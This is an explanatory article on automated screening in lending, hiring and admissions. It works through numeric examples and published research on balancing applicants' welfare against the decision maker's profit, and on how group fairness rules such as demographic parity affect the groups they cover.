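# Weighing the decision receiver's welfare against the decision maker's loss in automated hiring, lending and admissions

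## The two parties and what each stands to gain or lose

Automated screening uses statistical predictions to choose among applicants for things such as loans, jobs and university places. A bank predicts how likely each applicant is to repay, an employer how well each would do the work, and a university how well each would do in its courses. The institution then accepts the people whose predictions are good enough for its purposes. Designers have traditionally built these systems to maximise a single measure of performance, such as accuracy or revenue. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) was one of the early papers to include applicants' welfare in the design.

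Research on this subject borrows from welfare economics, which studies how the allocation of resources affects people's well-being. Part of the research is mathematical and concerns which rule for accepting people is best when both parties' interests count. The rest is empirical and concerns how much the institution gives up and whether the additional people it accepts end up better off, which is not always the case.

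The decision maker is the lender, employer or university that makes the decision and bears its financial or academic consequences. The decision receiver, which most papers call the "decision subject", is the applicant or borrower whom the decision concerns. Welfare is how well off the decision leaves its receivers. The decision maker's loss is the profit, accuracy or performance it gives up by not using the rule that is best for it alone.

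### From features to outcomes

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the parts of a screening system. Features are the facts the institution holds about an applicant, such as income, past repayments or exam grades. A statistical model fitted to past cases turns these features into a score, which is a prediction about that applicant, such as a 0.7 chance of repaying. The decision is to accept everyone whose score is above a threshold and refuse the rest. The outcome, such as whether a borrower repays or defaults, follows months or years later. Institutions see outcomes only for the people they accepted, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

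A repayment score is calibrated if its predictions match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't determine whom to accept. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) argues that prediction and decision should be kept separate, and points out that different people often do the two jobs. A software company may build the score, for example, while the bank's managers decide how to use it. The managers also need to know how much the bank gains or loses in each case, which the score doesn't include.

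### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a lender gains α when a borrower repays, loses β when a borrower defaults, and could earn γ by putting the money to some other use. If the chance of repayment is p, a loan brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average. As Scantamburlo and colleagues show, a lender who wants the highest expected profit should lend whenever

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

A lender that makes a loan of 400 at 25% interest gains 100 if the borrower repays and loses 400 if the borrower defaults, assuming that a defaulter pays nothing back and that the lender has no other use for the money. The lender therefore breaks even when the chance of repayment is 400/500, or 0.8. At 10% interest, it would need a repayment chance of about 0.91 to break even on the same applicants.

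A lender who only wanted to predict correctly as often as possible would treat a wrongly granted loan and a wrongly refused one as equally bad. The threshold would then be 0.5 under the general formula in *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), by Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues. In the example, a loan to somebody at that threshold loses the lender 150 on average. The most accurate rule and the most profitable rule can therefore differ widely, and neither depends on the borrower's gains and losses.

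### The borrower's side of the same loan

Suppose a borrower gains 300 from a loan they repay, because it paid for something worth more to them than the interest, and loses 200 if they default, through fees and a damaged credit record. If they repay with probability p, their expected gain is 300p − 200(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.4. If the lender refuses the loan, both payoffs are zero.

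| | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Break-even repayment chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | +100 | −400 | 0.8 |
| Borrower | +300 | −200 | 0.4 |

Above 0.8 both sides expect to gain from the loan, and below 0.4 both expect to lose. People between 0.4 and 0.8 would gain from a loan that a profit-maximising lender refuses them.

The stakes for each side vary a lot within that range. A marginal applicant is one close enough to the threshold that a small change in the rule would change the decision. If that applicant's repayment chance is 0.79, the loan costs the lender 5 on average and is worth 195 to the borrower. At 0.7, the lender loses 50 and the borrower gains 150. At 0.5, the lender loses 150 and the borrower gains 50, which looks like a bad bargain unless the borrower's welfare matters much more than the lender's. How far below 0.8 the threshold should go therefore depends on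 the welfare weight, the number that sets how much a receiver's gain counts against the decision maker's loss.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that a lender will realistically be choosier than the borrower, because a bank loses the whole amount on a default and earns only the interest on a repayment. In their simulation with US credit scores, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so the borrower breaks even at a repayment chance of two thirds. In one of their two versions, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so its break-even chance is again 0.8. The gap between the two parties remains but is much narrower than in the table above.

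In hiring the order can reverse, with the employer more willing than the candidate to risk a bad match. For a synthetic hiring dataset, Gupta and colleagues assume that the employer gains 50 from a successful hire and loses 2.5 from a failed one, while the candidate gains 8 by succeeding and loses 4 by landing in an unsuitable job. An employer with those payoffs and enough vacancies would hire anyone whose chance of success is above about 0.05, but a candidate benefits on average only if that chance is above one third. Candidates between the two thresholds would get offers that leave them worse off on average. Gupta and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, but the same reversal can occur whenever the decision maker has little to lose from a mistake, as when a lender charges enough interest.

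The receiver's payoffs are usually a matter of judgement. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues propose in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2023) that representatives of the people affected should set them together with experts. In their lending example, a repaid loan is worth +10 to the borrower and a default −5. Refusal is worth −1 to somebody who would have repaid, since that person has to spend time applying elsewhere, and 0 to somebody who would have defaulted. Including the −1 lowers the probability of repayment at which the borrower breaks even from 0.33 to 0.31. That probability would fall further for people with nowhere else to apply.

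### What to count as welfare

The figures of 300 and 200 depend on what is measured. An analyst can count access, meaning whether the person got the loan, job or place. Other options are later income, well-being as measured by survey questions about mood and life satisfaction, and avoided harm, such as a default prevented by refusing a loan. Access is the easiest to observe but the least informative, because using it means assuming that acceptance is good for the person.

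Whether a loan helped a borrower can depend on which measure of welfare is used. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) studied a Nigerian lender that randomly approved some applicants it would otherwise have denied. Three months later, those applicants reported substantially higher subjective well-being. The 2022 version, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, found no comparable change in income, spending or resilience.

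Repayment, which lenders already record, is a poor measure of the borrower's welfare. A borrower may repay by skipping meals or borrowing from somebody else, or may default on a loan that kept them in work for a year. Repayment records also don't show what would have happened without the loan. Welfare depends on the treatment effect, the difference a decision makes to a person compared with what would have happened otherwise. Ranking applicants by repayment puts someone with savings and a 0.95 chance of repaying ahead of someone with a 0.6 chance, even though the first may barely notice a refusal and the second may need the loan to fix the car they drive to work.

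Liu, Raji and colleagues define the treatment effect as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a person's outcome if the institution accepts them and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. An ordinary score predicts one outcome from past records, but predicting the effect requires either a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why past decision makers accepted some people and rejected others.

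Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, give the example of a school that has money to help some students prepare for an exit exam and trains a model to predict which students the help will work for. A more accurate model gets the school more passes for its money, but it leaves out how much passing is worth to each student.

Approval can also do harm, most clearly when a borrower defaults, which leaves them in debt and makes the next loan harder to get. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) examined 99% of the payday loans (small, expensive, short-term loans) that UK lenders approved over two years. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with otherwise similar people just below it. The loans briefly eased borrowers' finances, but in the following months they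 caused persistent increases in defaults and pushed borrowers over their overdraft limits.

That result does not hold for all expensive credit. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson reviewed the studies of digital credit, the short-term, high-interest loans taken out by mobile phone, and found none with statistically significant negative effects. They also found little evidence of consistent benefits. With so few studies, the absence of proven harm is only mildly reassuring, but it does suggest that whether a loan helps or harms depends on the product and the borrowers.

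### Loans and places

A bank can vary the number of loans it makes, within the limits of its funds. If it lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, it makes more loans, and applicants above 0.8 still get theirs. The change reduces the bank's profit.

A university with 1,000 places has no such freedom. Its threshold is the score of the thousandth student, and if it admits somebody new it must turn somebody else away. Rosenfeld and Xu note that much of the research on how people respond to prediction systems leaves out this dependence between applicants. Because of it, the university has to compare students with each other. Suppose Anna would graduate with probability 0.9 at this university and 0.85 at the one she would otherwise attend, while Ben's chances are 0.7 and 0.4. A university that ranks applicants by their predicted success admits Anna. The place would raise her chance of a degree by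 5 percentage points and Ben's by 30, so a university that cared only about the students' gains would admit Ben.

In the admissions example from Liu, Dean and colleagues, a college gains donations and better ratings when its students succeed, and loses rating points or scholarship money when they fail. Hiring resembles admissions when a firm has one vacancy, and is more like lending when the firm can expand.

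### Two fairness rules and the Pareto frontier

Much of the work on applicants' interests concerns groups, such as women and men or Black and white borrowers. A group fairness rule requires some rate to be equal across these groups. The two most common rules are easy to confuse.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, so a lender that accepts 40% of the men who apply must accept 40% of the women. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal acceptance rates only among the people in each group who would succeed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. A lender that accepts 48 of those 80 men and 30 of those 50 women satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 60% of the people in each group who would repay. Equal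 opportunity does not restrict how the lender treats applicants who would default.

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, in the example above, the rule would forbid a lender with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the 130 people who would repay, because that would mean accepting 80% of the men and 50% of the women. Equal opportunity always permits lending to exactly the people who would repay, but it is hard to apply in practice because lenders do not know how many of the people they refused would have repaid.

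Neither rule takes account of payoffs such as the borrower's 300 and 200, so a lender can satisfy either one with loans that leave people worse off. Gupta and colleagues add that equal acceptance rates among applicants who would repay do not guarantee equal benefits if a loan is worth more to one group than to the other.

The two parties can be compared directly using the Pareto frontier, the set of rules under which neither side can gain without the other losing. In the loan example, with a calibrated score and the same payoffs for every borrower, the frontier consists of the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 is too high for both parties because it excludes people with a repayment chance of 0.85, on whom the lender would have earned 25 on average and who would have gained 225. A threshold of 0.3 is too low for both because it admits people with a repayment chance of 0.35, on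 whom the lender loses 225 on average and who lose 25. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 towards 0.4 helps borrowers as a group but costs the lender money, and Hertweck and colleagues admit that their framework offers no principled way to decide where on the frontier to stop.

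## Theory: the best decision rule when both sides count

In the loan example, choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, between the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4, is a value judgement, but once somebody has made it, the best rule can be calculated. Researchers in educational testing worked out one version of this calculation in the mid-1970s. A version with separate scores for the two parties followed in 2020.

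### Test scores and utilities

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for somebody. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, counted sixteen models proposed since 1939 for assigning utilities to the results of hiring tests. The early ones measured the benefit to the employer, and by 1950 some did so in dollars. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted a second set of models, on test bias and fairness between groups.

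By the early 1970s, researchers had proposed several competing definitions of a fair test. Thorndike wanted institutions to accept each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed. Cole proposed the equal opportunity rule, which Hardt and colleagues brought to machine learning four decades later. The definitions often led to different decisions about the same applicants, and researchers had given institutions no way to choose between them.

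The alternative was to ask the institution what it valued and derive the rule from the answer. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) credits this approach to a 1975 paper by Gross and Su and to Petersen's own 1974 work. *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (Su, 1976) sets out the method in detail. Each applicant has one of four possible outcomes: accepted and successful, accepted and unsuccessful, refused but would have succeeded, or refused and would have failed. The institution assigns a utility to each outcome, separately for each group if it wishes. It then sets each group's minimum test score to maximize average utility.

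Suppose that P is the chance of success of the last person accepted in a group. Accepting that person rather than refusing them changes the expected utility by

P × [U(accepted, succeeds) − U(refused, would succeed)] + (1 − P) × [U(accepted, fails) − U(refused, would fail)].

When the number of places is fixed, the expected gain from the last person accepted has to be the same in every group. Otherwise, the institution could do better by moving a place to the group where the gain is higher. Suppose a university counts a graduate as +1, a dropout as −1 and any refusal as 0. The expected gain from accepting a student with a chance P of graduating is then 2P − 1. If the university counts a minority graduate as +2, the expected gain for minority students is 3P − 1. If the last majority student accepted has a 0.7 chance of graduating, the expected gain from that place is 0.4, so the university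 should accept minority applicants whose chance is as low as 0.47. Su's program searches for the right cut-offs by trial, raising them whenever they would accept too many people.

Su concluded that "a universal procedure for fair selection can never exist", because people who disagree with the utilities will consider the result unfair. The calculation also works in reverse, so an observer can infer the utilities an institution is acting on from its cut-offs. Su did this for the older definitions and found that Thorndike's and Cole's rules place extra value on correct decisions, or an extra penalty on mistakes, in whichever group has lower average performance and less predictable results. Petersen and Novick had already pointed out that, as a consequence, the two rules make admission harder for a minority that does better than the majority, as Su says of Japanese and Chinese Americans.

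These models still used only one set of utilities, which the decision maker chose. Su saw that applicants would often rank the outcomes differently. An institution may prefer missing a good applicant to accepting one who fails, while the applicant may prefer the chance to try. Su proposed that faculty and students set the utilities together or, in a business, that personnel staff and management do so. Applicants' interests therefore counted only as far as these groups included them in the utilities.

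### The weighted rule

In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give each person two scores. The profit score p is what the decision maker expects to gain by accepting the person, and the welfare score w is the change in the person's welfare if accepted. Refusal counts as zero for both. For a welfare weight α between 0 and 1, the best rule maximizes the total of (1 − α)p + αw over the people accepted.

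Both profit and welfare are sums over the people accepted. Accepting somebody therefore adds (1 − α)p + αw to the total, and refusing them adds nothing. What one person adds doesn't depend on who else gets in, so the decision maker can consider each applicant alone and should accept whenever

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0.

With α = 0 this is the ordinary profit-maximising rule, and with α = 1 the lender considers only the applicant's welfare. In between, a large enough gain for the applicant makes up for a loss to the lender. For example, one applicant in the earlier table has a loan that costs the lender 50 on average and is worth 150 to the applicant. The rule accepts this applicant when 150α ≥ 50(1 − α), which means α must be at least 0.25. At α = 0.25, each unit of the applicant's gain counts a third as much as a unit of the lender's loss.

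The same steps give a threshold for the whole loan example. Write r for the chance of repayment, since p now stands for profit. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the lender's expected profit is 500r − 400 and the borrower's expected gain is 500r − 200. The weighted sum comes to 500r − 400 + 200α, which is at least zero when

r ≥ 0.8 − 0.4α.

Rolf and colleagues prove that every rule on the Pareto frontier is the best rule for some value of α, as long as the institution may also decide by lottery. An institution that only wants a point on the frontier therefore does not need a more complicated formula. Likewise, a lender that sets a threshold of 0.7 is acting as though α were 0.25, even if nobody at the bank has considered a welfare weight. Rolf and colleagues use the same reasoning to express group fairness rules as implicit welfare weights.

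The rule assumes that welfare adds up across people. A gain of 10 for each of a hundred borrowers counts the same as a gain of 1,000 for one of them, no matter how poor any of them were to begin with. Rolf and colleagues defend this as the standard approach in economics and leave other ways of combining welfare to later work. An institution that cares more about the worst-off can partly compensate by giving their gains higher welfare scores.

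### What each step costs the lender

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the loan and their repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ten applicants fall in each percentage point. The lender accepts everyone whose chance is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Welfare weight α | Loans made | Lender's profit | Borrowers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.79 | 0.025 | 210 | 9,975 | 51,975 |
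| 0.75 | 0.125 | 250 | 9,375 | 59,375 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 300 | 7,500 | 67,500 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 400 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 600 | −30,000 | 90,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 brings in ten more borrowers, whose average chance of repayment is 0.795. On average, the lender loses 2.50 on each of them and each borrower gains 197.50, for totals of 25 and 1,975. Borrowers therefore gain 79 for every unit of profit the lender loses. By contrast, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 brings in a hundred more borrowers, on whom the lender loses an average of 75 each while they gain an average of 125, so borrowers gain less than 2 for every unit of profit lost.

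A lender that maximises profit lends until the next borrower would earn it nothing, which in this example happens at a threshold of 0.80. The first people it accepts below that threshold therefore cost it almost nothing, while each gains nearly 200. If the lender lowers its threshold by d, it loses 250,000d², and borrowers gain 200,000d − 250,000d². Halving a small d therefore roughly halves the borrowers' gain but cuts the lender's loss to a quarter.

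Each further unit of profit the lender gives up adds less welfare than the one before, so the frontier is a concave curve, bulging outwards. Rolf and colleagues prove that this holds in general by mixing two rules. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant and uses a threshold of 0.80 for heads and 0.60 for tails, it earns 5,000 on average and borrowers gain 65,000, halfway between the two rows of the table. Since the coin toss is itself a rule the lender could use, the frontier can't pass below the straight line joining any two of its points. Here it passes well above the line, because a plain threshold of 0.70 gives the lender 7,500 and the borrowers 67,500.

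If both columns are in money, α = 0.5 gives the largest combined gain, 80,000. At that threshold all of the gain goes to the borrowers, so a lender with overhead costs would go out of business. The useful range for a commercial lender is probably the upper part of the table. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 costs the lender about 6% of its profit and raises the borrowers' gain by about 19%. These percentages depend on the payoffs and on the even spread of applicants, so they don't predict what a real lender would lose.

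### When the first step is not cheap

The argument assumes that the decision maker is already maximising profit. A lender that has lowered its threshold to 0.70, perhaps because it has a social mission, loses another 525 by going to 0.69, while borrowers gain 1,475. A lender using the most accurate threshold, 0.5, is already losing 12,500 overall and loses about 150 more on each additional loan. A lender that starts out too strict, with a threshold of 0.90, would earn 2,500 more by moving to 0.80. A trial in which a lender accepts more people and makes more money may therefore show only that its old threshold was too high.

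The calculation changes again when the number of places is fixed. Suppose the lender has funds for only 100 loans and lends to people whose probability of repayment is above 0.90, earning 50 on the last of them. To lend to somebody at 0.79, it would have to turn away somebody at 0.90. The new borrower would gain 195 and the displaced one would lose 250, so borrowers as a group would be 55 worse off, and so would the lender. The original 100 loans are therefore best whatever weight borrowers' welfare gets, because lending to the people most likely to repay maximizes both the lender's profit and borrowers' total welfare.

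With fixed places, the institution should rank applicants by (1 − α)p + αw and select from the top until the places run out. The weight α matters only if profit and welfare rank applicants differently, as they do for Anna and Ben, the two students from the earlier example. If the university counts a graduation as its profit, Anna has p = 0.9 and w = 0.05, and Ben has p = 0.7 and w = 0.30, so Ben ranks above Anna once α exceeds about 0.44. Admitting Ben instead of Anna lowers the university's expected graduations by 0.20 and raises the two students' total welfare by 0.25, which is a large loss for that gain. A university with thousands of applicants might find a closer pair, such as two students whose chances of graduating are 0.70 and 0.69 but who would gain 0.05 and 0.30 from the place. Admitting the second student instead of the first would lower expected graduations by only 0.01 for the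 same welfare gain. The first swaps can therefore sacrifice little profit in admissions too, but only if applicants with similar predicted success differ in how much they would benefit.

The rule can also lead a decision maker to accept fewer people, because w may be negative. In the hiring example from Gupta and colleagues, the employer broke even at a success chance of about 0.05 and the candidate at one third. Hiring a candidate with a success chance of 0.10 gains the employer 2.75 on average, but the candidate loses 2.80 on average. If the two sides count equally (α = 0.5), the employer should not make the offer. The employer loses very little by giving up the first few offers, for the same reason as before.

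Suppose a lender earns 60 in late fees from a borrower whom the loan leaves 100 worse off. Under the rule, the lender refuses this borrower once α exceeds 0.375 and gives up the 60. If most of its customers were like this, raising α slightly past 0.375 would wipe out the business, while smaller weights would change nothing. Refusing somebody for their own good also overrides their decision to apply, which is hard to justify unless the welfare score is reliable.

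### When the scores contain errors

Lenders have to estimate both scores, and the obvious approach is to put the estimates into the same formula. Rolf and colleagues show that no other rule based on those two estimates can do better if the estimates are calibrated together, meaning that among people with the same pair of scores, the average profit equals the profit score and the average change in welfare equals the welfare score. Calibrating each score separately may not be enough, because the profit score can contain information about welfare that the welfare score lacks.

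If the estimates are not calibrated, there is still a limit to the damage. Compared with a rule that uses the true scores, the weighted total per applicant falls by at most

(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w),

where the errors are absolute sizes, without regard to sign. The reason is that an error does harm only if it reverses a decision, and it can reverse a decision only if it is at least as large as the amount at stake. If accepting somebody is worth 40 on the weighted scale and the estimate is too low by 8, the lender still accepts them and loses nothing. If accepting them is worth 5, the same error leads to a refusal, which costs 5.

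In the loan example with α = 0.25, the exact rule produces a weighted total of 22.5 per applicant. If the profit scores are off by 5 on average and the welfare scores by 20, the loss from these errors is at most 8.75, so the weighted total is at least 13.75. If the welfare scores are off by 100, the limit on the loss rises to 28.75. This exceeds 22.5, so the formula no longer guarantees that using the scores is better than refusing everybody. The limit describes the worst case and applies to the weighted total, so welfare alone can fall even when the total does well.

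The value of the best rule depends heavily on whether the people who are profitable to accept also benefit from being accepted. Rolf and colleagues study a model in which p and w are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.5, the best rule yields 0.28 per applicant if profit and welfare are uncorrelated, 0.35 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.20 if it is −0.5. The yield is lowest with a negative correlation because profit and welfare then tend to offset each other in the weighted sum.

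Errors also do less harm when p and w are positively correlated, because an accurate profit score is then indirect evidence about welfare. Suppose the errors in the profit score have a standard deviation of 0.1 and those in the welfare score 0.5. The formula that Rolf and colleagues derive then guarantees about 32% of the best possible total when p and w are unrelated, nearly half when their correlation is 0.5, and nothing when it is −0.5. In the loan table, which is the extreme case, the chance of repayment determines both scores, so a lender with a good repayment model needs no separate welfare model. This no longer holds when borrowers differ in how much they need the money.

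Giving more weight to welfare can reduce it. In one simulation, the welfare score was four times as noisy as the profit score and the correlation was 0.5. Raising α beyond a certain point lowered the welfare people received, because the rule shifted from the profit score, which was fairly accurate and carried some information about welfare, to the very inaccurate welfare score. In theory, the institution can fix this by re-estimating each person's welfare from both scores before applying the formula, but it needs direct measurements of welfare for some people to do so.

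### Abalone and YouTube videos

Rolf and colleagues tried the rule on two real datasets, neither of which involved applicants. The first covered 4,177 abalone, a kind of sea snail, and the decision was which to keep after catching them. Profit depended on meat weight and shell size. The public interest was ecological, so the "welfare" score rose with the animal's age and was negative for abalone under ten years old. Statistical models predicted both scores from sex and a few measurements of size and weight.

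Models trained on only 33 abalone, 1% of the full training set, still produced a useful range of compromises between profit and welfare. With 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving them any weight lowered welfare. Older abalone also tended to be more valuable (the correlation was 0.56), so a fisherman who considered only profit was already catching many of the right ones. A lender with very bad data on borrowers' welfare could be in the same position. Rolf and colleagues note that an institution can detect errors this large by checking its predictions on cases held out of the training data.

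The second dataset covered 39,817 videos that YouTube's recommendation system had promoted. The profit score depended on the number of views and was negative for videos with fewer than 100,000. The welfare score measured quality as the estimated probability that a video did not promote a debunked conspiracy theory, minus 0.95. Near the rule that maximises engagement, average quality rose by 1.1% for a 0.1% loss in total engagement. Near the other end of the frontier, with α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%.

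The curve has the same shape as in the loan example, but here it comes from real data rather than from an assumption about how applicants are spread out. We can learn little from it about the size of the trade-off for people, though, because nobody measured whether viewers were better off and the quality score was itself a prediction. Rolf and colleagues found that the curve matched 541 hand-labelled videos fairly well, but the quality score had been learned from those same videos.

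### Asking people what is at stake for them

The formula doesn't specify where the welfare scores come from. A randomised trial, like the one at the Nigerian lender, can show how much a loan helps people of a certain kind, but not that one applicant has a rich uncle and another is about to lose a job. Applicants know such things, so an institution could ask them. But if applicants give up nothing by answering, they all have a reason to exaggerate.

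Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) address this problem in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* for systems that make predictions about their users. Each user gains an amount v from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. This amount varies between users, and only the user knows it. If the system simply asks for v, every user will report the highest permitted number, and with identical reports the system ends up maximising ordinary accuracy.

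Sadi and colleagues propose an auction that takes place while the system is learning. Each person in the training data names a value as their bid. The system then trains a classifier, a model that assigns people to one of two classes, and weights each person's errors in proportion to their bid. Sadi and colleagues prove that raising a bid never turns a correct prediction about the bidder into a wrong one. This property makes truthful bidding possible, given the right prices. A person who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, and everybody else pays nothing.

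Suppose a correct prediction is worth 5 to someone. If a bid of 3 is enough to get it, they pay 3 whether they bid 5 or 10. If it takes a bid of 7, they get a wrong prediction and pay nothing if they truthfully bid 5, but pay 7 for something worth 5 if they bid 10. Lying doesn't help in either case. Most people pay nothing, because the classifier would have been right about them anyway.

The total paid depends on the type of classifier. For linear classifiers, which add up a person's features with a fixed weight on each, Sadi and colleagues prove that total payments stay below a constant however many people take part. A person may have to pay only if they are so close to the dividing line between the classes that their own bid can move it past them. Doubling the number of participants puts twice as many people near the line but halves each person's influence, so the two effects cancel. For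 nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the few most similar cases, payments grow in proportion to the number of participants wherever the outcomes are partly random. Each prediction there depends on only a handful of neighbours, so each bid keeps its influence however large the data set is.

In experiments with US census data, Sadi and colleagues predicted people's income class, using values they invented based on weekly working hours. Training on those values raised total welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When they instead made correct predictions much more valuable for one class than for the other, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by up to 21%. At most 20 people had to pay. These results depend on the invented values and assume that people bid rationally. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to bid truthfully even after learning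 that it was their best strategy.

The method suits medical diagnosis or career advice better than lending, since it assumes that people want a correct prediction. A borrower with a 0.5 chance of repaying gains 50 on average from the loan in the earlier table, and would want it even if "will default" were the more accurate guess. In an auction for loans, applicants would have to bid according to what the loan itself was worth to them, and their bids would reflect wealth as well as need. Sadi and colleagues raise this concern about their own auction, since some people cannot afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them. They suggest that the system could subsidise the payments, but a full refund would remove the price that keeps people from exaggerating how much they value a correct prediction.

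## Theory: group fairness rules and the welfare of the people they cover

Group fairness rules are easier to check than welfare, because anybody with the records can calculate acceptance rates. People who propose these rules usually want to help groups that lenders and employers have treated badly. Whether the rules help depends on how institutions comply, because a lender that has to equalise two rates will look for the cheapest way to do it.

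### What a lender does when acceptance rates must match

In the earlier lending example, the lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, while a borrower gains 300 by repaying and loses 200 by defaulting. Suppose two groups of 800 people apply, with repayment chances spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 in group A and from 0.2 to 1.0 in group B. If the lender applies a threshold of 0.80 to both groups, it accepts 100 people in group A (12.5%) and 200 in group B (25%).

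Under demographic parity the lender has to close this gap. It could accept 100 more people from group A or 100 fewer from group B, and either would cost it 2,500. Accepting 50 more from group A and 50 fewer from group B costs only 1,250, because the lender earns or loses very little on the applicants closest to 0.80. The most profitable way to comply is to lower group A's threshold to 0.75 and raise group B's to 0.85.

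| Rule | Thresholds, A and B | Loans, A and B | Lender's profit | Group A's gain | Group B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.80 and 0.80 | 100 and 200 | 12,500 | 22,500 | 50,000 |
| Demographic parity | 0.75 and 0.85 | 150 and 150 | 11,250 | 31,875 | 39,375 |
| Lower threshold for everybody | 0.75 and 0.75 | 150 and 250 | 11,250 | 31,875 | 59,375 |

Demographic parity leaves group A better off by 9,375. Fifty people in group B lose loans that were worth a total of 10,625 to them, so borrowers as a whole are 1,250 worse off. The lender also loses 1,250. In the last row, the lender gives up the same amount by lowering the threshold for everybody. Group A gains exactly as much as under parity and group B gains too, but the gap in acceptance rates is still 12.5 percentage points. That rule requires 400 loans. If the lender has funds for only 300, it can help group A only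 by moving loans from group B.

The thresholds also depend on the sizes of the groups. If group B had nine times as many applicants as group A, the lender would try not to move the larger group's threshold and would set the two thresholds at 0.71 and 0.81. A small group can therefore gain a lot from parity while each member of the large one loses little.

### The welfare scores implied by a fairness rule

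The lender in the second row behaves like a lender that follows the weighted rule from the previous section but uses peculiar welfare scores. Rolf and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If everybody in a group has the same welfare score w, the weighted rule, (1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0, accepts those whose profit score p is at least −αw/(1 − α). A lender that accepts group members whose profit score is at least t is therefore acting as if each of them had the welfare score

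w = −t(1 − α)/α.

In the example, the lender loses an average of 25 on the last person accepted in group A and earns an average of 25 on the last one accepted in group B. With α = 0.5, it acts as if any loan in group A created a benefit of 25 and any loan in group B caused a harm of 25. Rolf and colleagues show that the disadvantaged group (the one with the lower acceptance rate before the rule) always gets the positive score and the other group the negative one.

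Most decisions stay the same, so Rolf and colleagues construct a fixed set of welfare scores that are zero except for people whose decision the rule could change. Here, people in group A with profit scores between −25 and 0 get +1, and people in group B with profit scores between 0 and 25 get −1. As the permitted gap shrinks, only α has to change. A lender that must halve the gap acts as if one point of this artificial welfare were worth 12.5 in profit, and one that must close the gap acts as if the point were worth 25.

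The equivalence lets us compare the implied scores with what loans are worth to borrowers. An applicant in group B with a repayment chance of 0.84 would gain 220 from a loan, but under parity the lender refuses it as if it were harmful. The last borrower accepted in group A gains 175 but has an implied score of 25. A regulator might still want this result, for example to make up for past discrimination, but could not defend it as an estimate of how much individual borrowers gain.

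Rules with no fairness requirement also imply odd values. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) asked how much weight a planner who maximises total weighted welfare would have to give each person to make the same choices as a given classifier. Suppose a loan is worth 300 to a poor applicant and 100 to a rich one, and the classifier gives them the same score. A planner who is indifferent between the two must count each unit of the rich applicant's gain three times as heavily as the poor applicant's. More generally, if money matters less to people the more they have, a classifier that ignores income gives more weight to the gains of the rich.

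### When a stricter rule leaves both groups worse off

In the loan example, parity at least helps the group with the lower acceptance rate. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) show that parity does not always help this group when the institution trains a single classifier for everybody. They study a support vector machine, which separates people into two classes with a straight line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) and keeps the margin around the line as wide as possible. The fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership is associated with a person's distance from the line. They measure a group's welfare as the share of its members whom the classifier accepts.

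They then tighten the limit a little at a time. Over some ranges the line moves without passing any applicant, so the classifier fits the data less well but no decision changes. At other points the line passes one applicant, who may go from acceptance to refusal while nobody in either group gains an acceptance and the decision maker's errors grow. Hu and Chen found this pattern for men and women in a standard dataset of US adults. As the limit tightened, the two groups' acceptance rates rose and fell irregularly, and some stricter limits left both men and women with fewer acceptances than a looser one did.

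A parity measure captures only the gap between groups, so it cannot detect when a smaller gap leaves both groups worse off, a problem philosophers call levelling down. A classifier that accepts 40% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 10 percentage points. One that accepts 34% of men and 28% of women has a gap of 6 points and so looks fairer, although both groups do worse under it.

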